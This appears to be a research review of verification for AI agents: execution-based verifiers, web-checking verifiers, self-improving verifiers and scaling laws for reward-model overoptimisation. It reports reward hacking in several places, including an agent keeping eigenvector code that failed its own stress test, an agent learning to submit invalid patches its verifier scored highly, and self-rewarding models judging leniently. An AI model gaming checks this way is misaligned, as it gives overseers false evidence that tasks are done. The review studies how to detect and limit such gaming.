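A compiler turns each claim into required checks. For the final claim, that the task is done, the compiler is given only the task and basic information about the starting state. It isn't given the agent's account, so the agent can't shrink the goal to "the provided tests pass". A critic then looks for objections, which are cases where every check would pass although the claim is false, or where a correct result would fail a check. The compiler revises the checks to address them. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim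 remains unverified.

For each check, an oracle proposes a procedure, such as a test or a calculation, and an executor runs it. A judger reviews whether the executor ran it faithfully and whether the evidence is sufficient, and can order up to three reruns. None of these roles can award a pass. An ordinary program applies fixed rules to the results:

| Verdict, from best to worst | Evidence about the final result |
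|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check holds, on conclusive evidence |
| Supported | Every required check holds, but some evidence is weaker |
| Partial | Some checks are impossible to run, and the rest hold |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish, or all the evidence comes from the agent's record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory requirement is not met |

The rules treat a crash or a malformed answer as a failed check, never as support. But the protocol can't guarantee a correct verdict, because a language model still decides what the task requires and whether a check is adequate.

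### Choosing among finished attempts

Sun and colleagues tested selection among five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They recreated each attempt's final state by replaying its commands in the task's official software environment, and the system chose the attempt with the best verdict. They compared this with Kwok and colleagues' scoring method, which reads the trajectory without running anything.

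| Verifier | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Scoring, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (published result) | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Coverage | 86 | 36 |

When both methods used GPT-5.6 Luna, running checks led to six more solved tasks than the scoring method. However, Luna didn't provide the token probabilities that the scoring method normally uses, so that method had to rely on plain grades. Running checks beat the scoring method's best published result, which did use token probabilities, by about two tasks.

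The way the experiment handled ties also favours Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counted as solved if any of the attempts tied for first was correct, but a real system has to submit just one. Agent-as-a-Verifier is more likely to produce ties because it chooses from a handful of verdicts instead of giving fine-grained scores. Its six-task lead could also be due to chance. Even if the scoring method had won none of the tasks on which the two disagreed, a lead that large would arise by luck about 3% of the time, and any wins for scoring would raise that probability.

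Sun and colleagues attribute the lead to clearer separation between attempts, since 77% of the scoring method's scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Closely packed scores are a problem only when the differences between them are smaller than the noise.

### Six misses and a disputed pass

Agent-as-a-Verifier missed six of the mixed-result tasks, for three different reasons. On two, it verified a wrong attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had produced. In one of these, the agent was supposed to recover a database, and the verifier treated the agent's repaired copy as correct. On two others, it refuted the only correct attempt because it read one clause too literally. In one, a video task that named three permitted Python libraries, it rejected a program for also importing Python's built-in `sys` module. On the last two, the verifier couldn't run the decisive checks. One needed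 an image-segmentation model that wouldn't run in the verifier's sandbox, so every attempt came out as unverified.

The system also refuted an attempt that the benchmark had passed, this time with good reason. The task was to find the dominant eigenvalue λ and eigenvector v of a small matrix A faster than a standard library, with A × v equal to λ × v within a small tolerance. For a 2 × 2 matrix with top row (a, b), the agent's code computed the eigenvector as (b, λ − a). This is valid algebra, but if a is very large, λ and a can round to the same number, which makes λ − a zero.

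After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one with a ≈ −5.4 × 10²³ where this happened. The second entries of A × v and λ × v should have matched, but they were 0.53 and 0. The standard library handled the same matrix correctly. The benchmark had missed the fault because its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers.

Sun and colleagues call the attempt reward hacking. The agent kept the code after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix, but this alone doesn't show that the agent meant to exploit the tests. Either way, the code doesn't meet the condition stated in the task.

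### Checking while the agent works

Agent-as-a-Verifier can also receive claims from an agent during a run. It checks them in the background and returns any counterexample with the agent's next call. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, an agent that tries to stop without a certificate has to continue, up to three times for each final claim. Sun and colleagues ran the same agent, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and verifier, on three benchmarks:

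| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Only with | Only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (security) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Across the three benchmarks, 30 tasks were solved only with the verifier and 9 only without it. The difference of 21 tasks has a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier refuted that answer by analysis, and the agent then found the right one.

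The verifier made runs take roughly ten times as long, and the agent without it got no extra computation, so some of the gain could come from the agent working longer. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) told GLM-4.5 to keep searching the web after it had answered. This raised its accuracy from 19% to 27% on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, without any verifier. A fair test of Agent-as-a-Verifier would compare it with an agent that is sent back the same number of times without feedback, or one that spends the same computation on more attempts.

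The selection methods also took very different amounts of time. Generating an attempt took about three minutes and checking it took tens of minutes, while the scoring method needed about five comparisons per task at a few seconds each. Sun and colleagues list comparisons at equal computation as future work.

### Research agents

A research agent's answer often leaves no files to inspect, so the verifier has to consult outside sources. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepVerifier, a system that does this without solving the whole problem again. It summarises the agent's trajectory, compares it with 13 types of failure drawn from 555 annotated errors, and writes up to three questions about suspicious points, such as whether a source supports a claim. A web-searching agent answers the questions, and a judge scores the original answer from 1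 to 4.

The published percentages for an experiment on the web questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, correspond to these counts:

| Verifier | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | True-accept rate ÷ false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without web checks | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Web agent checking the whole answer | 20 | 3 | 1.8 |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 2.8 |

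Web access helped the verifier, and using it to check specific doubts helped further. Wan and colleagues observed that the web agent without targeted questions tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original errors. Overall, DeepVerifier judged only three more answers correctly than that agent did, because it also rejected more right answers.

Those rejections matter when the verifier sends answers back for another try. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on GAIA rose from about 52% to 60% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to 59% by the tenth. Later rounds fixed fewer wrong answers but still turned some right ones wrong. The verifier could also suggest an answer if it found one, so some of the improvement may come from it solving the problem itself.

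The paper's abstract reports gains of 8–11% on hard subsets of GAIA and XBench-DeepResearch with capable closed models. The detailed results support this for GAIA, where accuracy on the web questions rose 11 points. On XBench, accuracy started at 41%, peaked at 47% after two rounds, and was 44% after ten.

Unlike the other studies, Zeng and colleagues compare the work needed to find an answer with the work needed to check one. Their verifier is the search agent with different instructions. It lists the conditions in the question, searches for evidence on each, and scores an answer by the share of conditions confirmed. In one BrowseComp question, the agent must identify a 1992 video game whose series meets several further conditions, including that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. The agent has to search widely to find such a game but can check a proposed title with a few lookups.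 On average, GLM-4.5 made 75 tool calls to answer a BrowseComp question and 18 to check an answer.

Zeng and colleagues raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 30% to 40% in two ways. Having the agent make more attempts and take a majority vote took about 500 extra tool calls, while having a verifier check the existing attempts took about 100. The verifier also used fewer tokens for the same gain.

The strongest GLM-4.5 system, GLM-4.5 Heavy, reached 54.0% on 100 BrowseComp questions, up from 19.0% for a single attempt. It combined longer searches, 32 attempts per question and four checks of each attempt. A majority vote over 32 attempts reached 41% without the longer searches, so the verifier probably accounts for no more than about 13 of the 35 points gained. Four checks, at 18 calls each, use about as many calls as one attempt.

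The advantage nearly disappeared on xbench-DeepSearch, where adding a verifier raised GLM-4.5's score from 67.6% to 68.0%. One question there is about the maximum context length of a particular coding agent, and confirming a proposed number takes almost the same search as finding it.

### Does the underlying model matter?

Changing VAGEN's verifier model affected its accuracy less than removing its access to the computer. On the same attempts made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN was 83.1% accurate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the verifier, 82.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% with Doubao-Seed-1.8. All three are capable models, so the result doesn't show that a weak model would be good enough.

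DeepVerifier's gains varied more. It raised GAIA scores by up to 7.9 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and up to 3.0 with GPT-4.1. An 8B model trained partly on 4,646 verification examples gained 5.5 points, compared with 2.6 for a version trained without them. In each case the agent and the verifier used the same model, so a larger gain could reflect better checking or a better response to feedback.

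A model's accuracy on a task also doesn't reliably predict how well it checks answers. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, answered 43% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in one attempt, but Zeng and colleagues found it a poor verifier. They used GLM-4.5 to check its answers, although GLM-4.5 answered only 19% correctly itself. With 16 attempts per question and votes weighted by GLM-4.5's scores, accuracy reached 69%. The gain includes the benefit of voting, so it doesn't measure GLM-4.5's contribution alone.

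Sun and colleagues selected tasks where GPT-5.6 Luna had made known errors as a verifier, and replaced it with GPT-5.6 Terra in every verifier role. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth. Luna verified a wrong answer because it relied on the agent's ranking, while Terra gave the same attempt only a partial pass. Luna also refuted a correct attempt because the log didn't print a software version. Terra's reviewer found that other evidence in the log could establish the version, and the revised check passed. But Terra also treated the agent's repaired database as the ground truth and rejected the video program for importing `sys`. Because the tasks were chosen for Luna's mistakes, the test can't show how often Terra would introduce errors of its own.

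## Can verifiers improve themselves, and do agents gain from it?

Most of the verifiers described so far improved because people gave them a larger model, more labelled trajectories or more tools. A self-improving verifier changes in response to its own judgments or the agent's attempts, with little or no new human labelling. A team can retrain the verifier on a model's judgments, train the agent and the verifier together, or have a model rewrite a verifier program without changing any model weights. In each case, the verifier may improve without the agent solving more tasks, and the agent may improve for reasons unrelated to the verifier, so an experiment has to measure both the verifier and the agent.

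### The gap that drives the loop

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest loop, in which a model writes many answers, judges them itself, and then trains on those that passed. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus that of all the answers. It is the same measure as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, applied to a model that checks itself. If training reproduces the accepted answers faithfully, one round raises accuracy by the size of the gap.

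The gap depends on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering its answers added at most 0.3 points, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. The same model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. Smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing on sudoku, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for some models to check.

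Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for the largest and smallest models.

An invented example shows why. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 30% contain obvious errors and 30% contain convincing ones. The verifier accepts all the correct and convincing answers and a tenth of the obviously wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers raises accuracy to 55% in the first round and 57% in the second. Accuracy then stays at about 57%, because nearly all the model's answers now pass and further filtering barely changes the training data. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) makes the general point that the training signal depends on which answers the verifier accepts, whether or not they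 are correct, so repeated training removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the rest. If the convincing errors passed slightly more often than the correct answers, accuracy would rise at first and then fall.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports curves of both shapes. A model was trained for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, using different filters to select the solutions. The table shows its accuracy on the harder problems of MATH-500.

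| Solutions kept for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Right final answer | 45.5% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| Majority answer | 45.5% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| Right answer and reasoning that passes checks | 45.5% | 47.2% | 48.6% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 51.2% |

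In the first round, about a third of the solutions with right answers failed at least one reasoning check. Keeping them may have taught the model bad reasoning that happened to work on GSM8K. With the stricter filter, the model was still improving in the fifth round, so a loop can keep improving a model for more rounds when its verifier catches more errors.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this into equations. They assume that the usable part of the gap drives both abilities, with the solver improving at a rate α and the verifier at a slower rate β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the solver's total gain is

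total gain = usable gap at the start × α / (α − β).

The solver gains exactly the usable gap if the verifier never improves (β = 0), and twice that if the verifier improves half as fast as the solver. This is the theoretical case for improving both solver and verifier, and the exponential curves fit the training runs of several models. However, the equations measure ability by the model's confidence in its answers, not their accuracy, and a model can become more confident in its errors.

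### A verifier that has seen the solution

The verifier needs information that the agent lacks. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) supply this information during training as reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in its own proof can often find it by comparing the proof with a correct one. They therefore use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the reference solution and writes feedback on an attempt, and the student learns to produce the same feedback without seeing the reference. This method requires reference solutions but doesn't require anyone to label the errors.

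The tests used mathematics and science problems, not agent tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the verifier criticised it, and Qwen3-8B revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B usually failed, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science problems that it had never solved alone, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

The verifier itself had clearly improved. When it accepted the same share of solutions as the untrained verifier, three to five times as many of the solutions it accepted were correct. Its written feedback was better too. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced both verifiers' verdicts with the true ones, accuracy on the less difficult mathematics problems was still 3.2 points higher with the trained verifier's feedback than with the untrained verifier's.

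They then froze the verifier and trained the agent model inside the revision loop, rewarding it for a correct final answer. As a control, they repeated this with the agent model criticising its own work, without training as a verifier.

| How the agent model trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
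| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The trained verifier gave the best results, but about four fifths of the gain on the first attempt came without it. Most of that gain therefore came from practising revision rather than from a better verifier. The trained verifier mattered more when it was also used at test time.

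### Training agent and verifier together

A verifier trained only once may become less effective as the agent changes. The Qwen Team argue in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward can stay effective as coding agents become more capable.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, tested joint training on an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fills three roles using the same weights. It first learns to write questions, and the reward is highest for questions on which its own attempts get mixed scores. It then trains as a reward model that judges answers, and finally as the agent that searches for them. If the agent gets more than half its attempts at a question right, the model is asked to write a harder version in the next round.

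Over the rounds, the reward model got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini, and the agent answered more test questions correctly. A control run by Sun, Cheng and colleagues suggests the two gains are linked. Without training for the reward model, the agent stopped improving by the third round. The question writer had begun to produce unsolvable questions, and the reward model's scores on them were close to random. Because those scores were mixed, the questions looked useful.

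Training the reward model on self-made data delayed the plateau but didn't remove it. In the third round, adding real verification examples equal to 1% of an existing training set raised the agent's accuracy further. The equations of Sun, Liang and colleagues predict that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally no matter when it is added. The search experiment doesn't test this, because it added the data only late.

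*VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured three rounds of training on models that explain and plan driving. A judge finds the model's recurring failures, selects training examples that target them, and supplies the reward. When progress stalls, people review a few informative cases and help revise the judge's criteria. Each round retrains the driving model from the same starting point with the same budget, so any gain between rounds comes from the revised judge and its choice of examples.

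With training, the model's explanations improved much more than its driving plans. A separate judge that compares the model's reasoning with human-written references scored the reasoning at 60.6 before training, 67.3 after the first round and 71.6 after the third. The kind of judge that supplied the reward gave higher scores, which rose from 68.1 to 83.1. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths hardly changed, going from 2.14 metres to 2.18 and then 2.12.

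Experiments on reasoning and coding problems suggest that verifiers can improve during training and that training them helps the solver. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier made more errors as the solver changed. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the verifier's accuracy rose during training on three different models, without any labelled answers. *V1* (2026) trained one model to write code and to compare pairs of programs. Even without verification at test time, its first attempts were more accurate than those of a model trained only to write code.

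Several of these systems keep an outside check because joint training can go wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that a model that supplies its own reward can raise it by judging more leniently, and uses labelled examples to prevent this. *Cooper* (2025) relies on a rule-based checker for mathematics. In a test, 345 of the 360 answers this checker accepted were right, but it also rejected 204 correct answers. The answers it accepts are therefore safe to use as correct examples when training a reward model, but the answers it rejects can't be assumed to be wrong.

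*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses existing tests to determine which programs are correct. A newly written test earns a reward only if every correct program passes it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs the test catches. If the reward didn't depend on catching wrong programs, a test that every program passes would earn the full reward.

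### Rewriting the verifier program

A team that uses a model through a paid service cannot retrain it. *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes only a verifier program and the agent's memory. The method is for tasks such as writing, where no test can establish the right answer.

A language model proposes several verifier programs, each with a list of criteria and a rule for combining the scores. To compare them, the system takes a response and makes a copy with one deliberate flaw, such as a missing requirement or an unsupported claim. A good program scores the original higher than the copy. The system judges each program by its results on the type of flaw it handles worst, and picks the program with the best such results. This prevents good results on easy flaws from making up for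 a failure to detect others.

The agent then drafts a response to each task. The verifier finds the draft's weakest point, the agent repairs it once, and the verifier chooses which version to submit. A successful repair can also become a short general instruction in the agent's memory. At set intervals, the language model proposes new verifier programs based on the completed tasks. A new program replaces the old one only if it does better on the weakest type of flaw, wins more comparisons than it loses on separate examples, and doesn't get much worse on any type.

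A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, compared the new responses with the agent's ordinary ones. Across six benchmarks, it chose the new responses 59.0% of the time with Qwen3-8B as the agent and 57.2% with Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. This gain is smaller but easier to trust, because Qwen3.5-397B and the verifier are both Qwen models and may have similar biases.

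Xu and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Version | Preferred over ordinary responses |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.3% |
| Random choice of first verifier | 56.7% |
| No memory of successful repairs | 56.7% |
| Verifier never updated | 56.6% |
| No repair of the current response | 50.8% |

Repairing the current response accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points above parity, while updating the verifier accounts for only 1.7, which could be due to chance. But repair helps only if the feedback is good. Four other feedback methods, each also allowed one repair, averaged between 45.0% and 48.7% with the same agent across the six benchmarks. The new system chose its criteria with some help from a larger model, whose responses it compared with the agent's before the tasks began.

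There is separate evidence that updating improved the verifier. In two updates on a story-writing benchmark, its accuracy on the weakest type of flaw rose from 38% to 100% and from 46% to 100%, calculated from the scores that Xu and colleagues report. It also got better at selecting among natural responses, by 10.2 and 4.7 points. However, where the experiment isolated the effect of updating the verifier on the agent's responses, that effect was small.

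The only test with a full coding agent used spreadsheet tasks. The agent solved 17 of 75 tasks with the system and 13 without it. The verifier could first be updated after task 34 and next after task 67, so for most of the run it had been updated at most once.

### Searching for a verifier with labelled examples

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, instead start from model outputs that a benchmark has already graded. A language model writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which checks one property of an output. The system gives every set a priority,

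priority = F1 + α × exploration − β × number of functions + γ × feasibility.

F1 measures agreement with the grades, exploration is higher for sets the search has rarely visited, and feasibility is 1 if the set recognises more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones. At each step, the system takes the set with the highest priority, and a critic examines examples of outputs that the set wrongly accepted or rejected. Another call to the model then writes up to three revised sets. After 20 steps, the system keeps the best set, which never had more than six functions.

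The largest improvement was on ComplexFuncBench, which tests sequences of function calls, where the F1 of GPT-5.4's verifiers for GPT-4.1's outputs rose from 30.1 to 85.1. But at least six of the 20 starting sets of verifiers seem to have rejected every output, because their scores are exactly what rejecting everything would earn if F1 is averaged over correct and wrong outputs. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 mini's gain from 25.7 to 39.5 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, matches a change from accepting everything to rejecting everything.

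Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the same verifiers to outputs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The searched sets beat the starting sets in 16 of 20 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verifiers for IFBench improved by 54.4 points on these outputs, compared with 52.1 points on GPT-4.1's. However, the set behind the 55-point gain showed no improvement on Flash-Lite's outputs. The test used new answers to the same problems, so it doesn't show whether the verifiers work on new problems.

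GPT-4.1's accuracy rose when it could call the best verifiers on its drafts, by 17.0 points on IFBench, 6.6 on AIME, 3.9 on LiveCodeBench (coding) and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. The AIME gain amounts to four of 60 competition problems. The verifiers may not account for all of these gains, because the search had used graded answers to these benchmarks and the baseline GPT-4.1 was not prompted to check its draft.

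### When the verifier rejects everything

On the agent tasks of *VerifierBench*, models write a verifier from the task's instructions and environment alone. Depending on the model, these verifiers rejected 79–96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. Verifiers that rejected every solution to their task again caused most of the false rejections, accounting for 88–96% of them in the records of nine models.

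In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of allowed tools left out a harmless query that they used and the task permitted. GPT-6 Astra had written a test solution without the query, but never got a passing result for it because the model had used up its 20 program runs. In other cases, faulty verifiers passed their self-tests because the test solutions shared the verifiers' mistaken assumptions.

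Giving GPT-6 Astra more reasoning effort didn't help much. With one harness, the overall score rose by half a point, on a scale where constant rejection scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100, while the number of runs that used up the allowance rose from 4 to 77 out of 127. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, about a third rejected everything. In a self-improvement loop, such a verifier would never reward an attempt, so the agent would learn nothing about how to succeed at that task. Running the verifier on one solution known to be valid would reveal the problem.

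In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such errors by giving a verifier-writing coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will see, a searchable library of rules that tasks leave unstated, and nine principles, such as accepting correct solutions in unexpected forms. They measured the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counted a missing verdict as an error.

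| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All of these results use GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own harness did better on the three benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The nine principles mattered most on τ²-bench, where removing them lowered κ from 0.79 to 0.25. Without them, the agent used the extra information to write more checks, which rejected more correct solutions.

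Veritas also has a self-improvement loop. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one edit to the harness, and the loop kept it only if agreement improved on separate tasks. It kept four edits. Two added principles, and the other two changed results only on benchmarks outside the main comparison. Self-improvement thus contributed a small part of the system, which people mostly designed.

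Zhang, Bai and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether verifiers with higher agreement produce better agents. Agreement alone can't be used to predict this, because it combines two errors that affect a learning agent differently: accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers had the highest agreement but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so an agent learning from them could have many of its correct solutions rejected.

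## What happens when an agent is optimised against its verifier?

Selection and training both search for attempts that the verifier scores highly. Some of these are good, and others have flaws the verifier misses. A harder search finds more of both. The agent in *SWE-World*, for example, learned to submit invalid patches that its verifier scored highly. Overoptimisation occurs when raising the score further makes true performance worse.

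Random errors alone don't cause such a decline. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. On average, the share of any rise in score that reflects better quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the rise in score is a real gain in quality and the other half is lucky noise. Quality falls only if the search reaches attempts unlike those the verifier was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a verifier may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

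### A large model in place of the truth

The foundational measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised a 1.2B language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

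To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the KL divergence from the starting model:

KL = average of ln(P_new / P_old),

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to a response, averaged over the new model's responses. If the new model writes only a tenth of the responses that the old one did, each ten times as often, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Choosing the best of N attempts also changes which responses come out, although it leaves the model alone. In that case

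KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 0.6 for four attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### The two curves

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. (The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

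The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is back to zero. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 attempts. If a better proxy halves β, the peak gain doubles to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion attempts. Overoptimisation would then no longer be a practical problem for selection, though it could still be one for training, which can move a model much further.

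For large N, αd grows like √(ln N), as quality does in Reddy M and Karmakar's correlation model. Their model has no equivalent of β, so it can't predict a decline.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. But they chose the best-of-N formula using results from at most 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Predicting new results is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to three verifier sizes.

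### Larger reward models and more data

In the best-of-N experiments, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly and roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β did not follow as clear a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped more than going through the same data four times, which gave no improvement. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A 6B model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

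This is the clearest fitted law for reward-model size, but it predicts a preference score for single responses to chat-style instructions, not the share of tasks an agent solves, and no known formula converts one into the other. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the law doesn't account for mistakes that the gold model and its proxies share.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When trained to summarise Reddit posts, a 1B model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, and a 6.9B model less so. These methods use the same model as judge and writer, so the result doesn't show whether size helped with judging or writing. *Toward Alignment Scaling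 Laws* (2026) still relies on these two studies for its evidence on size and overoptimisation.

### Newer measurements

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied the missing scaling law for the amount of training data. They used a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of attempts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that peak grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

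This is because comparisons can only identify the best of the responses they cover, and the best of M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only about 41%. Their theory also suggests that the KL divergence should grow in proportion to ln M, because the data can't support any gains from optimising further.

This limit holds for a verifier of any size, but only if comparing two responses reveals nothing about the quality of others. A larger verifier might generalise better and so partly avoid the limit. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) and ln M fit almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), though the fit rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a calculation that imitates reinforcement learning on stored responses, but didn't train a model against the proxies.

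*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters to supply the preferences for training a 4B model to write stories, and a 32B gold judge to rate the results. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger ones produced better-rated writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer. Averaged over each run's five best checkpoints, the writer's rating was 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. The 163-point gap between the first and last means that the gold judge would prefer the better writer's story about 72% of the time. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8B judge produced a slightly better-rated writer than the 14B judge.

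A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories was again a poor guide to its value in training. The reasoning judges were more accurate, but in seven of eight comparisons the writer's rating peaked higher with a judge that didn't reason. Writers trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. With a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B writer peaked at about step 130 and a 4B writer at about step 320, so a stronger model may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner than Gao and colleagues' comparison suggested.

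The gold judge also has weaknesses. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A different judge compared the two kinds of writer on 80 prompts and preferred the one trained without reasoning in 42 cases, about half.

### The same faulty verifier in selection and training

School mathematics, unlike chat preferences, has right answers to check against. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) took an exact checker for GSM8K answers, damaged it in controlled ways, and used it both to pick among 32 answers and to train a 1B model. Without the checker, the model solved 20.9% of the problems in the selection test and 18.3% in the training test. Where Hou did two training runs, the table gives both.

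| Verifier | Accuracy, best of 32 | Selection gain kept | Accuracy after training | Training gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 14% | – | 61%, 83% (on other problems) |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% | under 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

Random errors hurt selection far more than training. Selection submits a single answer, so one false accept can be enough to get a problem wrong. Training averages over thousands of answers, so errors that favour no particular kind of answer mostly cancel out. If the checker flips a share ε of its verdicts, then

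average score = (1 − 2ε) × correctness + ε,

where correctness is 1 or 0. At ε = 0.1, right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still pushes in the right direction.

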